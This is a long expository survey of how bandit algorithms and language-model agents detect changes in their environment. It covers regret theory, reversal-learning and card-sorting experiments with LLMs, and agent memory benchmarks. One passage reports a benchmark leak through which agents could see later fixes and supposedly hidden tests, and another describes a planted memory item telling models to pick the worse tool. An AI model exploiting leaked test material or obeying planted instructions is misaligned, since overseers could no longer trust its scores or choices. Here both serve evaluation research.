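Choosing between tools is harder than tracking one of them, because the agent sees results only from the tool it uses. Theorists measure performance by dynamic regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always using the option that is best at that moment. Suppose the original tool works 90% of the time for half the year and 60% for the other half, while the backup always works 80% of the time. The backup is the best single choice for the year, since the original averages 75%, but switching at the right moment would give 85%. An agent that always uses the backup therefore loses nothing compared with the best single choice, but has a dynamic regret of 5 successes per 100 runs.

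Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied agents that choose the option with the highest plausible value, which is its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for options the agent has tried less. In one simulation, an option's success rate rises from 40% to 90% at round 3,000 and falls back at round 5,000. The standard algorithm, which never discards old results, finds the improved option quickly but takes very long to leave it after the rate falls. After 2,000 rounds at 90%, a plain average would need another 8,000 at 40% to fall to the 50% of the next-best option, though the bonuses shorten this somewhat.

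The same algorithm does much better when it uses only the last τ rounds. A shorter window causes more mistakes from noise, while a longer one causes more mistakes after each change. Garivier and Moulines calculate that the best τ is about 2√(T log T/Υ) for Υ changes in T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1. For two changes in 10,000 rounds, that is a window of about 430 rounds. The regret is then at most of order √(ΥT log T). They also prove that no method can guarantee regret of lower order than √T when changes are possible, whereas regret of order log T is achievable if nothing changes.

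Counting changes makes little sense when conditions drift gradually. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) instead limits the total amount of change. The largest change in any option's average reward at each step, summed over all steps, may not exceed a variation budget V. A single drop from 90% to 60% adds 0.3 to this sum, and so does a decline of 0.1 percentage points per run over 300 runs. With K options over T steps, the lowest regret any method can guarantee is of order (KV)<sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup>, up to a logarithmic factor in K.

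The exponents come from a worst case in which the best option changes at random every B rounds. If that option beats the others by only about 1/√B per round, the agent can't reliably identify it before the next change, so it loses about T/√B in total. The T/B changes of that size use up the budget V when B is about (T/V)<sup>2/3</sup>, which makes the loss about V<sup>1/3</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup>. Ten times as much change therefore roughly doubles the unavoidable loss. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the loss, and the average loss per round doesn't shrink however long the agent runs.

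A known budget for change also determines how fast an agent should forget. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) multiplies the weight of old rewards by 1 − K<sup>−1/3</sup>(V/T)<sup>2/3</sup> each round. For two tools, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 0.6, this corresponds to a step of about 0.0012. But an agent rarely knows in advance how much conditions will change.

Methods with a detector can avoid this requirement. Gerogiannis and colleagues extend the guarantees to tasks with several steps in *DARLING*, which reserves occasional episodes of random actions for detecting changes. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N changes in T episodes, the regret is of order √(SAH³NT), ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can improve on this order. They also found an error in the proof behind MASTER, the earlier method whose detector would almost never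 trigger, and they don't think the proof can be repaired.

### Assumptions that deployed agents break

DARLING's guarantee holds only if changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect its data, which can take a long time. Suppose there are five possible actions, one episode in 20 is a probe in which the agent acts randomly, and 10% of probes reach the hardest-to-reach situation. Collecting 30 samples of one action in that situation would take about 30,000 episodes, or 300 days for an agent that handles 100 tasks a day.

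Random probing is also too risky for many agents, but some systems don't need it. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies controllers that, when they work perfectly, leave only noise in the output. Any extra variation during normal operation then reveals a change. Most software agents have no known noise level to compare against.

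The theorems also require that the agent choose from a fixed, finite list of actions and that its starting situations not depend on what it did before. A language-model agent can write any text or command, and users often base their next request on its last answer, so the theorems don't cover such agents.

A method can still work where its proof doesn't apply. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten simulated benchmarks over 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average. Almost all the tests violated the proof's assumptions, yet DARLING earned more reward than every competing method. The benchmarks are small worlds such as grids of rooms, so the results are only weak evidence about an agent that answers email.

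### Regimes that return

DARLING deletes its data and resets the learner after every alarm. This throws away useful learning if the old conditions return, as the opponents do in the poker task. An agent that stores what it learned under each set of conditions only has to recognise which set it is facing.

The volatile phase of Behrens and colleagues' experiment is an example, because it alternates between only two regimes, 80% blue and 80% green. Consider an observer who knows both regimes and expects a switch about every 35 trials. Each green outcome multiplies the odds of the green regime by four. After a long blue period, three green outcomes in a row raise the observer's probability of the green regime to about 74%, and of green on the next trial to 64%. A running average with a step of 0.1, starting from 20% green, puts the probability of green on the next trial at only 42% after the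 same three outcomes.

This observer uses a hidden Markov model, which keeps a probability for each known regime and allows for a small chance of a switch at every step. Fang and Piray used such a model to analyse a second experiment, in which 723 people guessed which side of a beach a hidden sea lion was on. Because there were only two sides, every switch after the first brought back an earlier situation.

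Storing what an agent has learned saves more time when there is more to relearn. Estimating a single success rate of 60% to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 100 runs. A strategy against a poker opponent has many parts and takes longer to learn, but an agent that has stored one may need only a few revealing hands to recognise the opponent. Recognition time depends on how different the regimes look, not on how complicated the right response is.

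An agent with stored strategies can also mistake one regime for another. A new opponent may resemble an old one for ten hands and then play differently, so the agent needs to assign some probability to "none of these" and have a way to start a new entry. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) describes the same problem for models that adapt only through the text in their context. Old experience in the context can be out of date, misleading, or useful again once a regime returns.

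## How well language-model agents detect change

A language-model agent normally reads a record of its earlier actions and their results, then chooses what to do next, without running CUSUM or a Kalman filter. To test how well this works, researchers give a model a repetitive task, change the rules without notice and watch its choices. Like any other detector, the model can miss a real change or mistake a chance result for one.

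### Missing a real change

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose 100 times between two planets, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They ran the game 200 times per condition and estimated the learning rate (the step size of a running average) that best explained each model's choices. The estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.33 in this version, and from 0.09 to 0.22 in a second version where both planets paid out 25% of the time. At these rates, after a sudden change in a planet's payout rate, an estimate needs between 6 and 24 new results to move 90% of the way to the new rate.

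The models also rarely went back to the other planet. At the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after 1% to 2% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 10%. But the odds never changed in this experiment, so staying with the better planet was right, and at their best settings the models collected 73 or 74 of the 75 payouts that an ideal player would expect. The experiment is therefore evidence that the models update slowly, which would delay their detection of a change, but not that they miss changes.

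A follow-up experiment does change the odds. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), models repeatedly chose between two planets. The planets won 80% and 20% of the time, then 50% each, then 20% and 80%, before the cycle repeated. The odds changed once 7 of the last 10 choices were for a target planet, usually the better one, or after 16 trials if that hadn't happened. The models were told that the better planet could change several times and that even the better one sometimes loses. The human figures in the table are a rough reference.

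| | Switches after a loss | Trials spent on the old best planet after a reversal | Wins in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 7.3 | 120 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 7.2 | 126 |
| People | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

Choosing planets by coin flip would win 125 times on average, because the two planets' odds always add up to 100%. DeepSeek-V3.2 did far worse, and GPT-5.2 slightly worse. The game is hard for a slow learner because the odds change soon after the player has settled on the right planet. DeepSeek-V3.2's estimated learning rate for losses was about 0.03, so it would need at least 75 losses in a row to move 90% of the way to a new estimate. At the human rate of 0.76, it would need two.

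When the sets of odds came in random order instead of a fixed cycle, all three models stayed with the old planet for longer but won more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models respond to unpredictability by committing more strongly to one option. A simpler explanation may be that staying is sometimes the right choice in random order, because the odds can go from favouring one planet to 50:50 and back to favouring the same planet. This happens in about a quarter of the cases that count towards the measure, and never in the fixed cycle.

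### Adapting after a single error

Language models look much better on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a standard psychological test. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which attribute counts, and the rule changes after eight correct matches in a row. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people over 64 rounds. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than the people did, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as they did.

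The four better models mostly made perseverative errors, which means they kept applying the old rule after it had changed. People and DeepSeek-R1 made more errors of other kinds. The card test gives little reason to think that the four models were slow to notice a change, because a perfect player would also make mostly perseverative errors. The first error after each unannounced change is unavoidable and counts as perseverative. The player then has two rules left to try and picks the wrong one half the time, which adds an average of only half an error of the other kind per change.

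Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested whether a model can infer from one unexpected result that other answers have changed too. The model learns to answer "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words. At unannounced points, all four correct answers flip. A model that understands this needs only one error to update all four answers, because if the answer to "baf" has flipped, so has the answer to "teq". An agent with a database needs the same kind of inference to recognize from one failed query that its other notes may be outdated.

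In the sessions that Zeng and Wang classify as showing inference, models got about 80% of answers right on the trial after the first error, and people more than 90%. The 80% figure overstates how well models do in general, because a session qualifies only if its accuracy on that trial is significantly better than chance. Only 16% of sessions with the original open-weight models qualified. Across all of those models' sessions, accuracy on the trial was 45%, slightly worse than guessing. After the researchers trained the same models on other examples of the task, 76% of sessions qualified and accuracy rose to 77%. So a language model can infer a change from one error, but most of these models didn't without the extra training.

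Even in sessions where the models failed to adapt, a simple classifier was about 90% accurate at telling which set of answers applied from the models' internal activations just before a new word appeared. This doesn't show how soon after a flip the activations contain that information. In another experiment, Zeng and Wang trained the models only to represent the difference between the two sets of answers more consistently, and the share of qualifying sessions rose from 16% to 43%. So part of the problem seems to be how models use evidence of a change that they already have.

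In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) found mixed results with Alchemy, a more complicated game in which players apply potions to stones to make the stones more valuable. The potions' effects stayed the same for ten trials, then changed without notice for another ten. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse at first but then returned to their earlier level. GPT-4o had learned the first set of effects well but did no better after the change than a simple strategy that tries potions at random, so learning a task and relearning it are evidently different abilities.

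Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered after the change when the researchers gave them some general information about the game and asked them to summarise their observations after each trial. Without either aid, their performance collapsed after the change. Because the researchers removed both aids together, it isn't clear which one mattered more. Each result comes from only ten episodes.

### Why some results look rigid and others fast

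Some of the difference comes from how clear the feedback is. In the card test, a player who has found the rule knows after one error that it has changed. In the planet task, the better option loses 20% of the time even when nothing has changed, so a loss only multiplies the odds of a reversal by four. A model that handles clear feedback well may still handle noisy feedback badly, and an agent whose tools sometimes fail at random gets noisy feedback.

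The answer format may also matter. The models had to reply with a single token in the first planet experiment and a single letter in the second, so they couldn't work through the evidence in their answers. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that extended reasoning greatly improves how models draw conclusions from evidence but only modestly improves how they gather it. If that holds more widely, reasoning should help an agent interpret a run of failures more than it helps the agent discover that a tool it stopped using has been repaired.

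Larger and newer models tend to adapt better. In *Reflection-Bench* (2024), the five models with the lowest scores on a similar task kept favoring the same option after the odds reversed at trial 20. No model in that benchmark detected a simpler pattern in which the winning option switched every two trials. In Zeng and Wang's word task, larger open-weight models more often adapted after a single error. But in Alchemy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet adapted without a separate reasoning step, while o4-mini, a newer reasoning model, didn't.

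Prompts can make models less sensitive to change. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) had four models repeatedly choose an opponent for rock-paper-scissors. For the first 40 rounds, the model beat Sam 70% of the time and Alex 15% of the time. The odds were then swapped for another 40 rounds. Some prompts included the statement that Sam was not very good at the game, which was true at first. All four models adapted less well when the prompt included this sentence. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted, whereas Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed more flexible. Extended reasoning had limited effects. An outdated sentence in an agent's instructions can do the same damage as a stale memory, and the agent may be less likely to question it because it came from the user.

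*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) describes the test closest to real agent work. The agents arranged meetings using three groups of interchangeable tools, and only one group worked at a time. Over 90 turns, the working group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65. Every call to another group failed, so the feedback was as clear as in the card test, but the agents were not told when the working group changed.

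Ye calculates the share of calls that go to the group of tools that works in each period after a change, then multiplies the shares together. An agent that sends half its calls to that group in each of three periods would score only 0.5³ = 0.125. In a second condition, a prompt told the agent to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure.

| Model | Score with the normal prompt | Score with the switching rule | Turns completed when a new group took over (normal prompt) |
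|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 39% |

GPT-5.5's low score with the normal prompt is misleading. The model often called several groups in the same turn, including the one that worked, so it wasted calls but usually finished the job. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to commit to one group. It scored 0.82 when the second group kept working after turn 40 and about 0.4 when another group took over. The runs were identical until then, so the change must have caused most of the drop.

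The switching rule helped the two stronger models, so they were able to change tools. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite barely improved, even with exact instructions in the prompt. Ye used only simulated tools and ran the switching rule just eight times per model, but the stronger models' gains were large.

### Treating chance as change

The switching rule works so well in Ye's test because a working tool never fails there. Suppose an agent has one tool that works 90% of the time and a backup that works 80% of the time, and these rates don't change. If it switches after every failure, it will use the backup for a third of its runs and succeed 86.7% of the time, compared with 90% if it always used the better tool.

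Many agents write a short lesson after each run and read it before later runs. If a good decision fails by chance, the agent may write a lesson advising against it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether agents make this mistake.

The study uses 256 invented situations, each with a routine task such as exporting data or sending invoices. Two tools can do the task at the same cost. A log of at least 180 runs per tool shows that one succeeds 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The experiment then has three steps:

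1. A script describes a previous run in which an agent chose the better tool and it failed with a temporary error. In other versions the run succeeds, or the agent chooses the worse tool.
2. A language model reads about this run and writes a lesson from it. Its instructions come, with small changes, from ReasoningBank, a published method for building an agent's memory.
3. A new session of the same model sees the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. It then names the tool it would use first in the next run.

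The memory item was either a lesson or, for comparison, an irrelevant fact about the task. Nakayashiki registered the analysis in advance and ran 11 models on 9 October 2026, collecting 90,084 valid answers.

After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they had the lesson from that failure. The rate was 0.4% each with the irrelevant fact and with a lesson written from a successful run. The lesson from the failure contained no new data, because the model could already see the log and the previous result.

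One failure is very weak evidence against such a long record. In one sample log, the better tool succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. Another failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%. That failure would justify switching only if the agent already saw at least a 6% chance that the tool had just broken completely, but the log describes both tools as stable for months.

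Half of the logs also included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. With that statement, the lesson raised the rate of wrong choices by about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 points without it. A model that didn't see the statement could reasonably suspect that the fault was still there, so not all of the 11.6% are clear mistakes. That suspicion is harder to justify for the 4-point increase, because the model had been told that failures were one-off.

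By contrast, lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models given the resulting lesson chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for models given the irrelevant fact. ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, the writer has to consider why the run failed and suggest how to prevent it, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki didn't test this explanation separately, but both of the remedies he tried change those instructions.

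The first remedy is to tell the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend something else only if it wasn't. The second is to use the same instruction after successes and failures, and to let the writer say that nothing needs to change. The table gives the rate of wrong choices after the better tool fails by chance.

| Model | Normal lesson | Judge the decision | Same instruction for both outcomes | Irrelevant fact |
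|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
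| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The models differ much more than the average suggests. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance" and recommended keeping the better tool. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should try the other tool within the same run if the first one fails. That advice is sensible, but in the next session the model applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool. The error can arise when a model reads a lesson as well as when it writes one. Each model read only its own lessons, so the study can't separate these two sources of error.

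Testing whether a model obeys bad instructions would not have revealed the problem. Nakayashiki also planted a memory item that told the model, without giving a reason, to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never followed it and Grok 4.7 followed it in 4 of 1,024 cases, but lessons from chance failures misled both. An explanation may make the models more likely to follow a bad recommendation.

These mistakes would cause few extra failures in the short term. The better tool fails in roughly 13% of runs, and the lesson had almost no effect when the previous run had succeeded. If that pattern holds, an average model would have about 0.4 extra failures per 100 runs, and Qwen 3.8 Max about 1.2. There could be more for an agent that collects many such lessons or has no log to check them against, or fewer if later lessons correct earlier ones. The experiment had only one lesson, read once, and the models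 named a tool without running it.

A more important limitation is that no tool in the study ever really changed. A model that ignores every failure would get a perfect score, so the zeros for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol don't show that these models can tell chance from change. The remedies have the same problem. When a tool really breaks, the agent's decision to use it was still sound given what it knew, so under the first remedy the writer should not recommend anything else. The agent would have to notice the fault from the log as failures build up. Ye's test, by contrast, includes real changes but no chance failures. A better test would include both and report each model's false alarms and detection delays.

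### A long simulation

Agents in real jobs also have to act on a change before it is too late. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 11 models in charge of a simulated company's finances for 132 months. The economy goes through expansions, neutral periods and recessions, based on historical data with the dates removed. Each month the agent can make up to 20 enquiries, for example about the cash balance or market conditions. It can then update the company's accounts, try to raise money or do nothing. If the cash balance falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

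Money the agent raises takes one to six months to arrive, and the chance of getting it depends on the state of the economy. An agent that notices a recession only when cash is already short may therefore be too late, even if it then makes the right decision. Checking more carefully can also delay fundraising, because an agent can't update its accounts and raise money in the same month.

Only 16% of runs lasted the full 132 months. Larger models weren't reliably better, and one with 9 billion parameters clearly outperformed one with 397 billion. But the benchmark measures survival, and a company can run out of money for many reasons besides a missed recession. Han and colleagues would need to run the same company in a constant economy to find out how many failures the changing economy caused, much as Ye compared each change of tools with a run in which the old tools kept working.

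## Adapting through context and stored memory

An agent that has noticed a change must carry what it learned into its next task. If its weights are fixed, it can do this only through text in the model's context. Asawa and colleagues compared four ways of managing that text, including two published memory systems, Mem0 and ACE.

| Method | What the agent writes | When it reads it | How an entry disappears |
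|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Nothing extra: all prompts, actions, results and feedback stay in the context | At every step | Only when the history outgrows the context window |
| Notepad | Notes that the model updates at every turn | At the start of the next step | The model edits it out |
| Retrieved memories (Mem0) | Short facts extracted at every step | The ten most relevant facts, at every step | Mem0 compares new facts with stored ones and may revise or delete them |
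| Playbook (ACE) | Advice, updated after each task | During the next task | Through small edits, which leave most earlier entries in place |

Suppose the agent discovers after the database migration that Electronics has a second price column. If it keeps the full history, the old price queries stay in the text next to their results, and the model has to work out each time which ones still apply. If it keeps a notepad, the model can replace the old line, but if it words the new one badly, the original query result is lost. Mem0 may save the new fact without detecting that it affects the old one, and a later question about prices can then retrieve both, or only the old one. ACE makes small edits because repeated rewriting can gradually erase useful entries, as Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Routed Continual Learning*. However, small edits also make mistaken entries more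 likely to remain.

### Continual Learning Bench

The database, poker and radio tasks belong to Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026. The benchmark has three more tasks. In one, the agent fixes 19 bugs in two Python libraries and scores higher when a fix takes fewer steps. In another, it forecasts five years of furniture sales at three stores but sees only one store's latest year at a time. In the last, it estimates survival rates for 36 groups of patients with a fictional disease, using five studies that measure different variables under different names.

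Each task has a hidden structure that the agent can't know beforehand but can learn from earlier items, such as where a library's core code is. A series of existing test questions wouldn't test this kind of learning, because solving one competition maths problem helps little with the next. Every task also appears to change partway through. In the radio, sales and disease tasks, only the available data change and the hidden structure stays the same. The agent should keep what it has learned in those three tasks, but revise some of what it has learned in the others.

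To measure gain, Asawa and colleagues run each system once with its memory and once with a reset before every item. To average across tasks, they divide the difference in reward by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (r<sub>with</sub> − r<sub>without</sub>) / (r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>without</sub>)

In the database task, for example, Claude Code gained 13.85 of a possible 31.8 points (40 minus the 8.2 it earned without its history), or 43.6%. The table gives averages over all six tasks for the two models that ran with several kinds of memory.

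| Memory | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code (condenses its history as it grows) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
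| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Full history produced the highest gain overall. On GPT-5.4 alone, ACE gained less than half as much as full history at more than three times the cost. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but Mem0 matched it in gain and cost. The results are therefore stronger evidence against ACE and the notepad than against stored memory in general.

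Memory can also worsen performance. In the poker task, five of the 12 systems won less with memory than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the unit of the stakes) when it kept its notes and 317 when it started each hand afresh. The same model did slightly better with full history than when starting afresh, so its notes probably misled it. In a talk about the benchmark, Asawa suggested that a model may be too confident in its notes to revise them, but called the question open.

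### Splitting gain into stability and plasticity

The total gain is the sum of its stability and plasticity parts, each weighted by its share of the items. Only the first item after each change counts towards stability, so that part is small by construction. Even if Claude Code answered question 21 perfectly with its history and scored zero without it, that would add only 1/31.8, or about 3 percentage points, to its gain in the database task. The split can be used to compare systems, but not to judge which of the two abilities matters more.

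The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code adapted best. ACE and full history with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so their gains came from repeated experience within one set of conditions and did not carry over to the next.

One agent's sales forecasts were unstable. It changed its long-term view twice because of small differences in a score that covered 75 forecasts at once. After scoring 0.945 out of 1, it decided it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and it predicted about 228 a year for the next five years. When its score fell slightly, to 0.936, it predicted growth of 16% a year, reaching 580 in the fifth year.

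In the disease task, an agent's 15th dataset lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent had seen those variables in earlier studies, but it decided the groups came from "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimates. Asawa and colleagues call this a failure of plasticity, although the agent's mistake was to ignore old knowledge it needed.

The database task may not test whether an agent can notice a change by itself. Asawa and colleagues write in their paper that the agent must detect the migration, but Asawa said in the talk that the model is told about it. If the talk is right, the task tests only whether the agent can work out which old facts are still true, which is also hard.

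### Newer models and mixed jobs

In late 2026, Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, whose models are now several generations old. Its averages differ slightly from the paper's. Full history and Claude Code tie for the highest gain at 24.1%, and ACE has 7.7%. On GPT-5.4, Mem0 is now ahead of full history, with 22.4% against 18.9%.

Philip and colleagues tested newer models on a modified version of the benchmark. They closed a leak in the bug-fixing task that had let an agent find later fixes in the library's version history and the supposedly hidden tests in its workspace. They also stopped files from carrying over between items in the sales task, because those files gave every system a second memory, even those with only plain context. The original scores on these two tasks are therefore less reliable than those on the other tasks.

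The main difference is that Philip and colleagues added 97 customer-service conversations from a bank and shuffled all seven tasks into one stream of 398 items, so a poker hand might follow a database question. Before each item, a language model (the router) reads the new prompt and short descriptions of the existing memories, then picks one of those memories or starts a new one. In the table, 0 is roughly the score of GPT-5.4 without memory and 1 is the maximum.

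| Model | No memory | One shared history | Separate histories | Separate memories of several kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 |

A single shared history barely helped, and it made Claude Opus 5 slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from giving each kind of job its own history. The setup in the last column adds other kinds of memory, including statistical models that estimate growth rates, and costs 65% to 72% less than the shared history. The router rarely made serious mistakes with the stronger models. When Philip and colleagues assigned the memories by hand instead, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 improved by less than 0.015.

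The comparison somewhat favours separate histories, because each could hold 100,000 tokens (word fragments), while the shared history had to fit all seven jobs into the same amount of space. Philip and colleagues also chose the kinds of memory while developing the system on Continual Learning Bench, so the last column may overstate how much using different kinds helps on other work. A real agent with one job, such as maintaining one database, would gain little from routing.

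*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These percentages are lower than its pass rate on the levels it attempted, because failing one level also forfeits every later one. An agent that passes about three quarters of the levels it attempts would get similar results.

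The benchmark does not measure how much memory helps, because every system kept its memory from task to task. Measuring that would require a run in which the agent forgot everything between levels. The main comparison is between allowing one attempt per level and allowing a second attempt with feedback on the first. The second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

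### Entries that make an agent worse

*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* measured the value of individual memory entries. The researchers saved the memories of four systems partway through a task, removed one entry at a time and compared the scores on later items with and without it. Between 12% and 33% of the entries were harmful, meaning that the whole 95% confidence interval for the entry's effect on the score was below zero. Only about 2.5% of entries with no effect would meet that test by chance. Mem0 had the fewest harmful entries, and Trace2Skill, which turns past work into written skills, generally had the most.

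The same researchers built a system called RIKA that controls which entries the agent can read. RIKA admits a claim at once if a tool's output directly confirms it. It admits a generalisation only when supporting observations outnumber contradicting ones by three, which would hold back a lesson drawn from one chance failure. It deletes any claim that stays below its threshold for three updates in a row. On average, RIKA beat full history with all four models, by 0.046 to 0.120 out of a maximum of 1, but it was the best system in only 14 of 24 combinations of model and task.

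RIKA's rule can be slow to respond to a real change. If 20 observations support a generalisation and none contradict it, 18 contradictions are needed to bring the count below three. CUSUM would have the same problem without its floor at zero. Capping the count would shorten the delay. So would recording which database version each claim applies to, as RIKA does for some claims.

Rewriting stored text too often is another risk. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly condensed its own memories. The memories helped at first, but after enough rounds the agent did worse than with no memory. RIKA avoids this by rebuilding its text from the stored claims after each update, so errors in wording can't accumulate.

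Some memory is usually better than none. In *SCLATE* (2026), a test of ten models over 346 rounds, every form of memory scored higher than no memory. But agent software often has built-in memory, and adding a separate memory system to such software lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

### One changed fact can invalidate others

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should no longer plan a cycle commute, even though the second message doesn't mention cycling. The first memory depended on the unstated assumption that the user can cycle. A search for memories about commuting will find the one about cycling but may well miss the one about the broken leg, because it has few words in common with the search.

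In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 such cases and hid them in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one. For example, a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in a flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as in the leg example. Three questions follow each history. The table compares CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' own memory system, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the history in its context and was the best of the nine plain models.

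| Question to the assistant | Gemini 3.1 Pro: same fact / linked fact | CUPMem: same fact / linked fact |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% / 69% | 91% / 89% |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% / 14% | 78% / 75% |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% / 55% | 32% / 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized that a fact was outdated when asked about it directly, but mostly accepted the old fact when a question assumed it was still true. Its overall score was 55.2%, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.4. Chao and colleagues examined two smaller models and found little sign that either connected the new message with the old one before a question arrived.

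The assistant often failed even when the new fact had been stored and retrieved. With LightMem, another memory system, the search returned the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions of the first two kinds, but the assistant still failed 99% of those that took the old fact for granted. When a new message came in, LightMem found the matching old memory in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

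CUPMem updates stored memories when the new message arrives. It searches for memories about the same subject and about subjects the change might affect, so if the user reports a broken leg, it also checks memories of their routines. A language model then decides whether to keep each memory, mark it as outdated, replace it, or record that the current state is unknown. Outdated memories stay in the store as history, which is useful if the leg heals and the user starts cycling again. CUPMem raised the score of GPT-4o mini, a much older model, from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the model still did badly on the ordinary request for a commute.

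Every case in STALE contains a real change, so the benchmark doesn't penalise a system that discards memories too readily. A fair test would include cases where the old memory remains true. Some of the changes are also debatable. In one example, a user who is used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The system is meant to conclude that the user has moved away, but the user could be on holiday.

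### Changes without any message

CUPMem can act only when it receives new information. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) study changes that produce no new information. In their example, an agent looks up a phone number, finds the friend it belongs to and sends that friend money through Venmo, a payment app. It saves the recipient for next time. The number then passes to another contact, and the agent's next payment goes to the wrong person. The saved note was correct when the agent wrote it, and it still matches the new request.

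Ren and Zhang store each memory together with the facts it was derived from and a way to check them. For the payment, the agent stores the phone number, the contact it belonged to and that contact's email address. Before the agent reuses the memory, a short program looks up the number again. If anything differs, the agent solves the task from scratch. The program doesn't call the language model, so checking takes little compute.

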